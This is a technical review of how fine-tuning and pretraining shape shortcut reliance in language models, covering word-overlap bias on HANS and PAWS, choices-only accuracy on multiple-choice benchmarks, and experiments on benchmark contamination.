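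The PAWS result is weaker evidence. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) gives the share of true paraphrases in the Quora version of PAWS as 28.2%. On that set, a model scores 28.2% by always answering yes, 50% by guessing at random and 71.8% by always answering no. The untuned RoBERTa's 51.8% is close to the score for random guessing, and the fine-tuned model's 29.6% is close to the score for always answering yes. Fine-tuning evidently made the model much more likely to answer yes to such pairs, but the untuned model may already have had little ability to classify them correctly.

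Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Looking at the Overlooked* on BERT, an older and weaker relative of RoBERTa, and reported results separately for the two halves of HANS. In the table, "for" means pairs on which the habit gives the right answer, and "against" means those on which it gives the wrong one. The last two columns show results after training on samples that Rajaee and colleagues balanced so that each label had the same mix of high-overlap and low-overlap pairs.

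| Examples per label | MNLI | HANS, for | HANS, against | For, balanced training | Against, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 | | |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 9.3 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 49.6 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 69.8 | 35.1 |
| 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 56.4 | 98.1 | 3.3 | 84.9 | 17.5 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 15.8 |

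*Accuracy in per cent.*

Untuned BERT answered yes to 57.5% of the entailed pairs and 46.9% of the others, so it was close to guessing and did not lean noticeably towards "no". After fine-tuning on 32 examples per label, it answered yes to nearly every pair in HANS, while its MNLI accuracy had risen by only five points.

For RoBERTa-large, I found these separate scores only after fine-tuning. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned the model on 16 MNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7% on pairs where answering yes because of word overlap is right, and 7.4% on pairs where it is wrong. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, accuracy on the pairs where yes is right fell only from 99.0% to 92.3% on the part of HANS that tests plain word overlap, so the model answered yes to shuffled sentences almost as often as to intact ones.

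None of this shows that the knowledge was gone. A fine-tuned model could still give "yes" a slightly lower probability when "cat" and "mouse" change places, but its accuracy won't reflect the difference if "yes" is far more probable than the other answers in both cases.

### How a few examples teach the habit

MNLI's training data does reward predicting entailment from word overlap. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and found 2,139 labelled entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction. Entailment is therefore the correct label for 90% of these pairs, compared with a third of the whole set.

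But such pairs make up only 0.6% of the data. At these rates, a random sample with 512 examples per label would contain about eight full-overlap pairs that support the habit and one that contradicts it. A sample with 32 per label would more often than not contain no supporting pair, yet that was enough to bring BERT to 98.3% and 3.3%. BERT probably learned a broader pattern, such as that entailed sentences tend to resemble each other, and applied it to full-overlap pairs.

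Rajaee and colleagues' balanced samples serve as a control because overlap does not predict the label in them. With 32 or more examples per label, balancing weakened the model's reliance on overlap, but even with 512 per label the model scored 86.8% on one half of HANS and 15.8% on the other. With 16 per label, balancing made the result worse. The scores also vary widely between runs, with some standard deviations above 20 points.

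Rajaee and colleagues infer that the bias does not come from pretraining. They are right about the untuned model's answers, but if a bias appears after a few dozen examples and mostly remains when the cue is removed, pretraining has probably left the model with features that make the bias very easy to learn. For example, BERT may represent a sentence and its reversal almost identically, so that any training that rewards "yes" for similar sentences also rewards it for reversed ones. This is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

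Zhang and Pavlick tested a stronger overlap cue. They started with versions of Llama 2 7B already trained on varying amounts of MNLI, then trained them further on machine-written pairs, chosen so that every entailment had full word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on pairs with full overlap but no entailment dropped towards zero. Further training on ordinary MNLI pairs usually left HANS scores higher than further training on machine-written pairs did.

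### Staying close to the pretrained weights

Since they thought that fine-tuning was overwriting something useful, Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. In its basic form, such a penalty changes the training loss to

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is one of the model's parameters, $\theta_i^{0}$ is its value at the end of pretraining, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with a very large $\lambda$ the model stays where it was. In between, a parameter moves far only if that reduces the task loss a lot.

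The penalty improved results on all three challenge sets, by amounts that Utama and colleagues call "promising". This fits their explanation, but a penalty on all weight changes slows the learning of a new heuristic as well as the loss of old knowledge, and either effect could explain the better scores on HANS.

### Larger models and longer training

A year later, Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on all 393,000 MNLI training pairs. They tested the models after one epoch and after six, using the part of HANS that deals with plain word overlap. They ran each model six times and reported medians.

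| Model | Epochs | MNLI | HANS overlap, for | HANS overlap, against | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
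| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

The paper measures the habit by subtracting the "against" column from the "for" column, and this difference shrank for every model with longer training. For BERT-base, the improvement is mostly illusory. Its difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but its average accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, so the model had largely traded wrong yeses for wrong noes. The two RoBERTa models did learn to tell the pairs apart.

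RoBERTa-large is also the model that Utama and colleagues tested in 2021. Fine-tuning it on about 1,500 MNLI examples produces the overlap bias. After six passes through the full training set, the model shows almost none, and it does far better on such pairs than the untuned model did on HANS as a whole. The tests are not identical, and Bandel and colleagues used an added output layer instead of a prompt, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The harm seems limited to an early stage of fine-tuning, at least for this model and this bias.

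The change barely shows in ordinary test scores. Between the first and sixth epochs, RoBERTa-base gained only 1.2 points on MNLI, while its accuracy on examples where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer rose by 67 points.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn better from rare examples, such as the few MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap habit, and that this ability comes from pretraining. As indirect evidence, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and found that RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base by 33% on improbable sentences but only 8% on probable ones.

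Longer training helps less reliably than size does. Rajaee and colleagues compared 3 epochs with 20 and found almost no difference on the "against" half of HANS, where BERT went from 29.3% to 32.6% and RoBERTa stayed at 48.2%. But *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes a significant improvement in BERT beyond 10 epochs. BERT's results are also unstable. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary MNLI training averaged 9.5%, plus or minus 9.8 points, on the overlap pairs that go against the habit.

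Models fine-tuned on all of QQP still did poorly on PAWS. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large classified 23.9% of the non-paraphrases correctly. ELECTRA-large, the best model that Bandel and colleagues tried, classified 42.0% of the non-paraphrases and 56.6% of all pairs correctly. Always answering no would be correct for 71.8% of all pairs.

### Repetitions with decoder models

BERT and RoBERTa predict a missing token from the text on both sides of it, whereas most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token from only the preceding text. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, tested Meta's OPT family of decoders at seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They either fine-tuned a model on 16 examples or put 16 examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The second method amounts to testing the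 base model with some help on the format, so this is also a before-and-after comparison.

With MNLI examples in the prompt, most of the untuned models scored close to 50% on the overlap part of HANS. Only the 30-billion-parameter model did well, in four of ten runs. Fine-tuning did not lower scores on average. The fine-tuned 13-billion model scored 8 points higher than the untuned one, and the two 30-billion models scored the same. More training data improved the smallest models' MNLI scores, but their HANS scores stayed poor.

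These averages are for checkpoints that Mosbach and colleagues chose by accuracy on ordinary test items. When they instead chose the checkpoint with the best HANS score from each run, smaller models also did well. Choosing a model by its score on the test overstates the performance a developer would get, but the result suggests that reliance on word overlap can appear and disappear within one training run.

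Newer decoder models still rely on word overlap after fine-tuning. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small subset of MNLI. Llama scored 92.0% on MNLI, 99.9% on HANS pairs where relying on overlap gives the right answer, and 39.2% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Qwen scored 92.8%, 99.2% and 45.1%. A training objective that made right answers likelier after a description of sound reasoning, and less likely after a description of the shortcut, raised the scores on the last group only to 47.5% and 50.3%. RoBERTa-large, with about a twentieth of the parameters, did much better on the overlap pairs after training on all of MNLI, so the amount of task data may matter more here than model size.

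Gao and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning. Zhang and Pavlick test an untuned Llama 2, but with a randomly initialised output layer, so its answers reveal little about pretraining. Small models may score low even before fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with worked examples in the prompt. The clearest before-and-after figures for reliance on word overlap therefore still come from RoBERTa and BERT.

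### Fixed labels and listed options

These sentence-pair tasks have the same possible answers for every item, whereas each multiple-choice question has its own options. In multiple-choice questions, the word overlap that can mislead a model is between the question and an option.

Kavumba and colleagues looked for cues of this kind in COPA, a test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event from two alternatives. When they shuffled the words inside each alternative, RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on normal COPA items and tested it separately on the items that most of the shuffled-word models had solved and on the rest. After eight training examples, it scored 83.0% on the first group and 55.7% on the second. After 100, it scored 87.9% and 54.2%.

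Most of that gap was already there after eight examples, which hints that it came from pretraining, but there is no score for zero examples. Shuffled words also still carry legitimate information. "Bottle", "liquid" and "poured" are related in any order, so the solved items may just have been easier.

The two formats also turn the same score into an answer differently. Let $s$ be a model's score for how strongly one sentence follows from another. With fixed labels, the model answers yes when $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$. With listed options, it picks the option with the highest $s$, so the threshold has no effect. Suppose fine-tuning on sentence pairs leaves a model with $s=0.95$ for "The cat chased the mouse" and $s=0.90$ for "The mouse chased the cat", both far above $t$. On a set like HANS, it would answer yes to both and appear to ignore word order completely. If the same two sentences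 were listed as options, it would choose the right one.

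## Answering without the question, prompted and fine-tuned

For their choices-only test, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a benchmark's training split if it had one. Otherwise they divided the test set randomly in half, trained the model on one half and scored it on the other.

Given only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro with prompting alone and 41% after fine-tuning, compared with 10% for guessing. The model could therefore already beat guessing without the question before this fine-tuning, which then raised its accuracy considerably.

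The last column of the table gives $s$, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare. If a model recognises the right option on a share $s$ of the items and guesses evenly among $n$ options on the rest, its accuracy is $s+(1-s)/n$.

| Benchmark | Chance | Fine-tuned on options alone | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
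| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

*MMMU-Pro is a visual benchmark, and the model saw neither the image nor the question.*

For the prompted model on MMLU-Pro, the share is 14%.

Chandak and colleagues repeated the training with DeBERTa-v3-large, an older model about an eighth the size of Qwen3-4B. It did about as well as the larger model on TruthfulQA v2, HellaSwag and MMLU, which makes memorised test items a less likely explanation there. On the ten-option benchmarks MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, its training loss did not fall, and it ended up no better than a model that always gives the same letter. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to DeBERTa's inability to connect so many options with their labels. Qwen3-4B found cues in the same options, so a low choices-only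 score can reflect weak symbol binding even after fine-tuning.

### Wrong options written by a language model

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. A random guess is now much less likely to be right, but the fine-tuned classifier scored 41%, about the same as the 39% on MMLU. A classifier that could spot and discard all six added options, and did as well on the remaining four as on MMLU, would also score 39%. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks don't contain the same questions. Still, the extra options seem to have done little to lower the score of a model that had learned what they look like.

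Chandak and colleagues give examples of items that the classifier got right. In one, about which cell components bacteria lack, the right option lists six components and each of the others lists three. In another, about the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature, nine options end in "J/K" and the right one is just "0".

The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B got the entropy question wrong even when given the whole item. It correctly calculated that the gas gains about 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. But the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total change is zero. Choosing the option without a unit, "0", would have given the right answer. It's less certain that the classifier chose "0" because it lacked a unit. Chandak and colleagues inferred that cue from reading the options, and they don't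 report testing whether the classifier's answer changed when "0" became "0 J/K".

The fine-tuned classifier scored still higher, 61%, on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that has a language model write whole tests from documents. A difference between human and machine prose can't explain this, since a model wrote the right answers as well as the wrong ones. It may write the right ones at greater length or in more detail.

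Another possible explanation is that correct answers are spread unevenly across positions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal benchmarks, points out that a model that favours one position will beat chance without the question if the correct answer is often there. In the GPT-4o question sets described earlier, B or C was correct about 80% of the time, so always choosing the more common of the two would score at least 40%. Chandak and colleagues compare their scores with random guessing, not with always choosing the most frequent letter, so they do not rule this explanation out.

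Not every benchmark has this problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found no leakage in the four-option questions of LEXam, a set of law exams, and attributed this to how the options are written rather than to the subject.

### Human and machine endings in HellaSwag

Each HellaSwag item has four possible endings. The right one comes from existing text, either a video caption or a how-to article. The first GPT model, from 2018, generated candidates for the three wrong ones, and a filter kept those that other models often failed to reject.

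Many of the wrong endings are easy to reject by current standards. In one item from *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, a bearded man is talking to the camera. In the right ending, he holds up a razor and begins to shave. In one wrong ending he is eating on a ladder, and another switches to a man playing someone else's flute. A reader who has not seen the passage would probably still choose the razor ending.

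In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 public validation items. In 85.1% of them, it found at least one wrong ending with utterly implausible wording, such as car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

Grammar is a weaker cue than it first appears from their figures. Gemini flagged errors or typos in 24.1% of right endings and in 68.6% of sets of wrong endings, but each set has three endings that could contain an error. If errors were independent, 68.6% of sets would correspond to about 32% of individual wrong endings.

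Chizhov and colleagues also tested models with the passage removed. The table gives accuracies worked out from their breakdown of right and wrong predictions.

| Model | Method | With the passage | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | cloze scoring | 46% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | cloze scoring | 62% | 47% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | cloze scoring | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | cloze scoring | 84% | 62% |
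| OLMo 2 32B | cloze scoring | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | options listed | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B | options listed | 86% | 50% |

*Chance is 25%. Rounding may put a figure off by a point.*

The Pythia row matters most because this base model probably saw little test-like material in pretraining, yet it scored 12 points above chance without the passage. Pretraining teaches a model to give high probability to human-written text, and the right ending in HellaSwag is the human-written one. A model can therefore favour that ending without any training on the benchmark.

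Part of that lean may come from the scoring formula. Chizhov and colleagues averaged the log-probability over an ending's tokens, and this average tends to be higher for longer endings because later tokens have more preceding context. Correct endings also tend to be longer. With the passage in place, Llama 3.2 1B was correct on 72% of items when the correct ending was the longest, and on 59% otherwise.

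The fine-tuned model's 87% is well above every score in the last column, although those scores come from a different model. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a tendency that pretraining already produced.

Chizhov and colleagues tried to correct HellaSwag by selecting a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that models prompted without the passage score lower on GoldenSwag, but their fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on it. They cite their DeBERTa results for the 87% on HellaSwag, so the six-point difference may partly reflect a difference in models. Even so, the cleaning did not remove the patterns a classifier can learn.

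One possible explanation is that prompting reveals only the cues a model already uses. Removing the items those cues solve leaves the difference between human and machine prose, which the model can learn from labelled examples. Discarding items with clumsy correct endings could even make that difference clearer. Chandak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the result shows that a low prompted score is poor evidence that a benchmark is safe to train on.

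### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains that the benchmark's multiple-choice options began as reference answers for grading free-form replies, so many were deliberate paraphrases of each other. In the multiple-choice version, each question had one right answer and four or five wrong ones.

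If two options are paraphrases of each other, both must be wrong, because only one option can be right. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. A test-taker can eliminate both without knowing the song.

Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, turned this into a rule and added a second rule, to choose the odd one out. For example, most of the options for a question about staring at one's reflection in a lake predict drowning, falling in or some other mishap, and one says that nothing happens. Guessing would score 22.4% on the 256 questions they examined. Crossing out options that imply another option, then guessing, scored 57.1%, and always choosing the odd one out scored 73%. Using whichever rule left fewer candidates for each question would score 79.6% by their hand labels,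 though they say this may be slightly too high because of a labelling mistake. The score was 66.6% when Gemini 1.5 Pro made the judgements without seeing the questions.

These cues depend on the whole set of options, so they disappear when only two are left. Evans, Chua and Lin therefore made a version with one right and one wrong answer, choosing wrong answers of similar format and length where possible. They doubt that models had been exploiting the old cues, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version. That is weak evidence, since the expected score from guessing more than doubles when the number of options drops from five or six to two.

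The new version is the one on which the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reached 83%. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) identifies some of what remains. Its classifier uses six simple features of an answer, such as word count, hedging and whether it opens with a negation, and no language model. It picks the true answer 68.9% of the time. Negation is the strongest cue, opening 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones. Someone who always chose the answer that opens with a negation, and guessed when both or neither did, would score

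$$50\%+\frac{25\%-6\%}{2}=59.5\%.$$

In *It Is Time to Move On from MCQs* (2025), a summary of their work, Chandak and colleagues write that GoldenSwag and the new TruthfulQA "ended up worsening the problem". This is doubtful for TruthfulQA. When results are converted to the share of correct answers recognised, Turner and Kurzeja's rules score 57% on the old version as run and 74% with hand labels, while the classifier scores 66% on the new version. A fair comparison would train the same classifier on both versions.

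### How separable right and wrong options are

Two-option benchmarks allow an exact statement of what such a classifier measures. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the ordered pair of answer texts when the right one comes first, and $P_2$ the distribution when it comes second. If both orders are equally likely, the best possible strategy is to pick the order that makes the observed pair more probable. Since $\max(a,b)=\frac12(a+b+|a-b|)$, its accuracy is

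$$\frac12\sum_x\max\{P_1(x),P_2(x)\}=\frac{1+\text{TV}}{2},\qquad \text{TV}=\frac12\sum_x|P_1(x)-P_2(x)|.$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the pair gives no hint of which answer is right and 1 if the right answer can always be identified from the pair. An accuracy of 83% implies a distance of at least $2\times0.83-1=0.66$, and a better classifier might reveal a larger one. If half of the benchmark's 790 pairs served as the test, sampling error could shift the 83% by about four points and the 0.66 by about 0.07.

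The six surface features alone imply a distance of at least 0.38. The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 may come partly from subtler stylistic cues and partly from knowledge. "No, water cannot be turned into wine" is a complete statement, so a model with a little knowledge of chemistry can judge it without the question. Total variation does not distinguish style from knowledge. A test that paired "Paris is the capital of France" with "Lyon is the capital of France" would have a distance close to 1 for anyone who knows the answer, even with no stylistic cues.

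*Judging by the Cover* helps separate style from knowledge with 131 new items that reverse the usual cues. In these items, the false answer has features typical of true ones, such as an opening negation or extra length, and the true answer is a bare assertion. The paper compares classifiers trained on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs with classifiers trained on a cleaned set of 476, on which the six-feature classifier gets only 52.2%.

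| Classifier | Trained on all pairs | Trained on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

*Accuracy on the items with reversed cues, where guessing gives 50%.*

After training on the full benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B did far worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned to follow surface cues even when they pointed to the false answer. Training on the cleaned set, which serves as a control, did less harm. This is some of the best evidence so far that regularities in a benchmark can cause answer-selection bias.

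These results cover only the five classifier families, out of nine, for which the improvement was statistically significant. The cleaned set is also 40% smaller, so classifiers trained on it may have learned less overall, although their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Without scores from before training, it is unclear how much of the bias was there at the start.

### What the gain over prompting can mean

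The 18-point gain on MMLU-Pro compares one model before and after training, but the starting point was probably not a base checkpoint. Qwen lists the training stage of Qwen3-4B as "Pretraining & Post-training" and releases the pretrained model separately as Qwen3-4B-Base. Chandak and colleagues write only "Qwen3-4B", and elsewhere in the paper they run a model of that name in its no-thinking mode, a feature of the post-trained release. The prompted 23% therefore can't be credited to pretraining alone. The model may have learned from instruction data to choose an answer from the options alone, or picked up cues that are common in tests.

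Part of the gain may also come from learning an unusual task. A chat model that receives ten options and no question may try to guess the question, or may choose almost at random because nothing seems to be asked. Fine-tuning teaches the model to pick the most likely option anyway. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a control model on options without known cues, perhaps those of LEXam, and then testing it on MMLU-Pro without the questions. A score well above 23% would mean that the original model could already use more of the cues than it showed.

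Training on options alone also teaches cues more strongly than training on whole items. When the target is the right letter, the gradient on that letter's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. With the question present, a model that can answer it might start at $p=0.95$, so the gradient is small. With the question removed, it might start at $p=0.1$, which makes the gradient 18 times as large, and almost nothing but cues can reduce the loss. In training on whole items, cues should matter mostly on questions the model can't yet answer, so Qwen3-4B would probably learn less about them than the 41% suggests.

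Much of this uncertainty would be easy to remove. Qwen3-4B-Base is public, so a researcher could fine-tune it on whole MMLU-Pro items and compare its choices-only accuracy before and after. Any worked examples in the prompt should come from another benchmark so that they don't reveal MMLU-Pro's cues.

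## Training on the test items themselves

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the choices-only accuracy of 17 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters by removing the question from six benchmarks. They left out chat models because these may refuse to answer without a question. They then trained some base models on the test items to find out whether contamination could produce the scores they had seen.

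Many of the 17 models scored well above chance. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the passage and 89.2% with it. Qwen2-72B exceeded 50% on four of the six benchmarks. It averaged 48.8% on MMLU but exceeded 50% in more than half of the subjects. All the models were close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often just numbers or combinations of true and false.

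Cao and colleagues also point out that almost every model kept more than half of its normal MMLU score without the question. This is less striking than it sounds, because Llama 2 7B, which normally scores about 43% in their tests, would keep more than half of that by guessing.

A checkpoint without chat training can therefore still have answer-selection bias, but some of these checkpoints may have had training that resembles fine-tuning. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the developers of InternLM2 ended pretraining with 24 billion tokens of selected data, including public datasets from Hugging Face, after filtering out data related to test sets. They released the checkpoint from before this phase as InternLM2-7B-Base and the one from after it as InternLM2-7B, which is the name used in the survey. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) describes a model outside the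 survey whose last pretraining phase amounted to benchmark-specific training, because it mainly used the training sets of benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag.

Some low scores may again mean only that a model can't handle the prompt. Llama 2 7B scored about 28% on HellaSwag even with the passage in place.

### Shuffling and replacing the options

To test whether letter preferences explained the high scores, Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, still without showing the question. The average score on ARC fell only from 38.37% to 38.19%, and results on the other benchmarks were similar. A lucky match between the models' preferences and the answer key therefore does not explain the scores. The models may still have had such preferences, because a model that always answers C scores about 25% on a balanced test both before and after shuffling.

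Cao and colleagues next tested for a preference for certain answer texts. They kept each right answer but replaced the three wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. A model that simply favors the right answer's text should still choose it.

| Qwen2-72B without the question | Original options | Wrong options replaced | Share of the lead over chance that remained |
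|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.8% | 35.3% | 43% |
| C-Eval | 53.2% | 32.5% | 27% |
| CMMLU | 43.9% | 30.7% | 30% |

*C-Eval and CMMLU are Chinese tests covering many subjects, like MMLU.*

The models' attraction to individual answers thus explains some of the lead, but most of it depends on the original set of four options. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised these sets, along with the correct answers, during pretraining.

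### Memory or inference from the options

A model could produce the same pattern of results without having seen any of the items. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer on that basis. Both strategies work in any order of the options but fail when the other three are replaced with options from unrelated questions. Even a preference for long answers could help less after replacement, because a right answer that is slightly longer than its original wrong options may not be the longest when the new ones come from questions with answers of very different lengths.

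In 2024, Balepur and colleagues looked for memorised items in Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. When given the options without the question, these models beat the score from always choosing the most frequent letter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers then restored the question but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or printing the right answer next to all four letters. Only a model that remembered the right letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline just once, by very little. This is good evidence against exact memorisation, but a model that remembered an answer's text and not its letter would also fail the test. Cao and colleagues have this kind of memory in mind, because it would survive shuffling the options.

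Balepur and colleagues also had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. They examined 43 cases on ARC in which Llama 2 70B wrote an answerable question and reached the right answer. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original, though the wording was never identical.

The match was closer for the reasoning models in Balepur and colleagues' 2025 study. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong option. The models may have inferred the questions, but a model that had seen an item before might also recall the gist of its question. Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule out leakage.

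The argument that memory isn't the whole explanation is stronger for HellaSwag. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the passage, an average of 68% of models' choices stayed the same, and many of these were wrong. Pythia 1B repeated a wrong choice on 39% of the items and a right one on 32%. Remembering the answer key would not make a model repeat its mistakes, so something in the endings themselves must influence its choices. Some of the right choices could still come from memory.

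Pythia is also not a fully clean baseline. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports substantial contamination with both HellaSwag and MMLU in the Pile, Pythia's training data. But since HellaSwag's right endings come from existing text, a corpus can contain a right ending without the three wrong ones. A model could then recognise that ending without having seen the benchmark.

### Fifteen subjects in training and fifteen held back

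Only the developers can check most models' pretraining data, so Cao and colleagues contaminated some models themselves. They chose base models that scored near chance without the question and trained them for four epochs on growing numbers of test items from MMLU, CMMLU and HellaSwag. Accuracy without the question rose with the number of items, with a correlation above 0.92 on every benchmark, and ended close to the best scores in their survey. This result alone doesn't show whether the models memorized the items or learned cues, because training on more items also gives a model more chances to learn cues.

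Their main experiment adds a control. They picked 30 subjects from a benchmark, trained a model on the test items from 15 of them, chosen at random, and then tested it on all 30 with the questions removed.

| Model and benchmark | Subjects | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | trained | 30.8 | 63.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | untrained | 27.7 | 36.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | trained | 33.3 | 62.9 | 29.6 |
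| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU | untrained | 32.0 | 34.4 | 2.4 |

*Accuracy without the question in per cent; gains in percentage points.*

The gain was 23.5 points larger on trained subjects than on untrained ones for MMLU, and 27.2 points larger for CMMLU. Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause, because shortcuts would have helped on both groups of subjects. Memorization of the items is the most obvious explanation for such a large difference. Training on a benchmark's test items can produce very high choices-only accuracy in a model that starts near chance.

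However, the control doesn't rule out cues that are specific to a subject. A model trained on law questions could learn what wrong options look like in law, which would help with other law questions but not with physics. This would raise scores only on the trained subjects, as memorization does. Holding back half of the questions within each subject would be a stricter test. Cao and colleagues also don't describe the training text in detail. If it consisted of whole items, as real contamination usually would, the model learned to answer without the question even though the training text included it.

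### The gain on subjects outside the training data

More than a quarter of Llama 2's gain also appeared on MMLU subjects it had not trained on. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 8.8-point gain, which has a standard error of roughly one point because fifteen MMLU subjects contain about 3,700 questions on average. The 2.4 points on CMMLU might be chance. The paper also reports only one split and one result for each model, and another training run could have turned out differently.

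Cues that carry over between subjects could easily explain the 8.8 points. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, trained on options alone, reached 39% on unseen MMLU items, above Llama 2's 36.5%.

Format learning is another possible explanation. Llama 2 7B's poor score on HellaSwag with the passage suggests that it had trouble with listed options, so training may have taught it to name the letter of an option it already favoured. Llama 3 8B would have had less to gain if it handled letters better from the start. If training did teach the format, some of the 8.8 points would reflect a bias that the base checkpoint already had and training only made visible.

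Training may also have exposed the model to content that overlaps with the untrained subjects. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that all the commonly used benchmarks they examined contain near-duplicate questions, or questions whose text gives away the answer to another. They had to filter these out to measure contamination properly. Cao and colleagues mention no such filter. MMLU also has closely related subjects, such as high-school and college biology, which a random split can place in different groups.

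A control model trained on lettered questions without MMLU's cues would help to separate format learning from the other explanations.

### How much pretraining leaves in memory

Cao and colleagues tested their models right after training them on the test items for four passes. Test items that leak into pretraining data are usually mixed with more unrelated text, and models forget much of that exposure.

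Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark items into the pretraining data of small models and compared accuracy on those items with accuracy on items they had held back. Their largest model, which had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, scored 52.1% on the held-back items, 67.6% on items it had seen four times and 95.4% on items it had seen 144 times. Models today often train on far more text than that, and the effect fades with more text. When the researchers inserted four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, four times each, accuracy rose by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, on ordinary text, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

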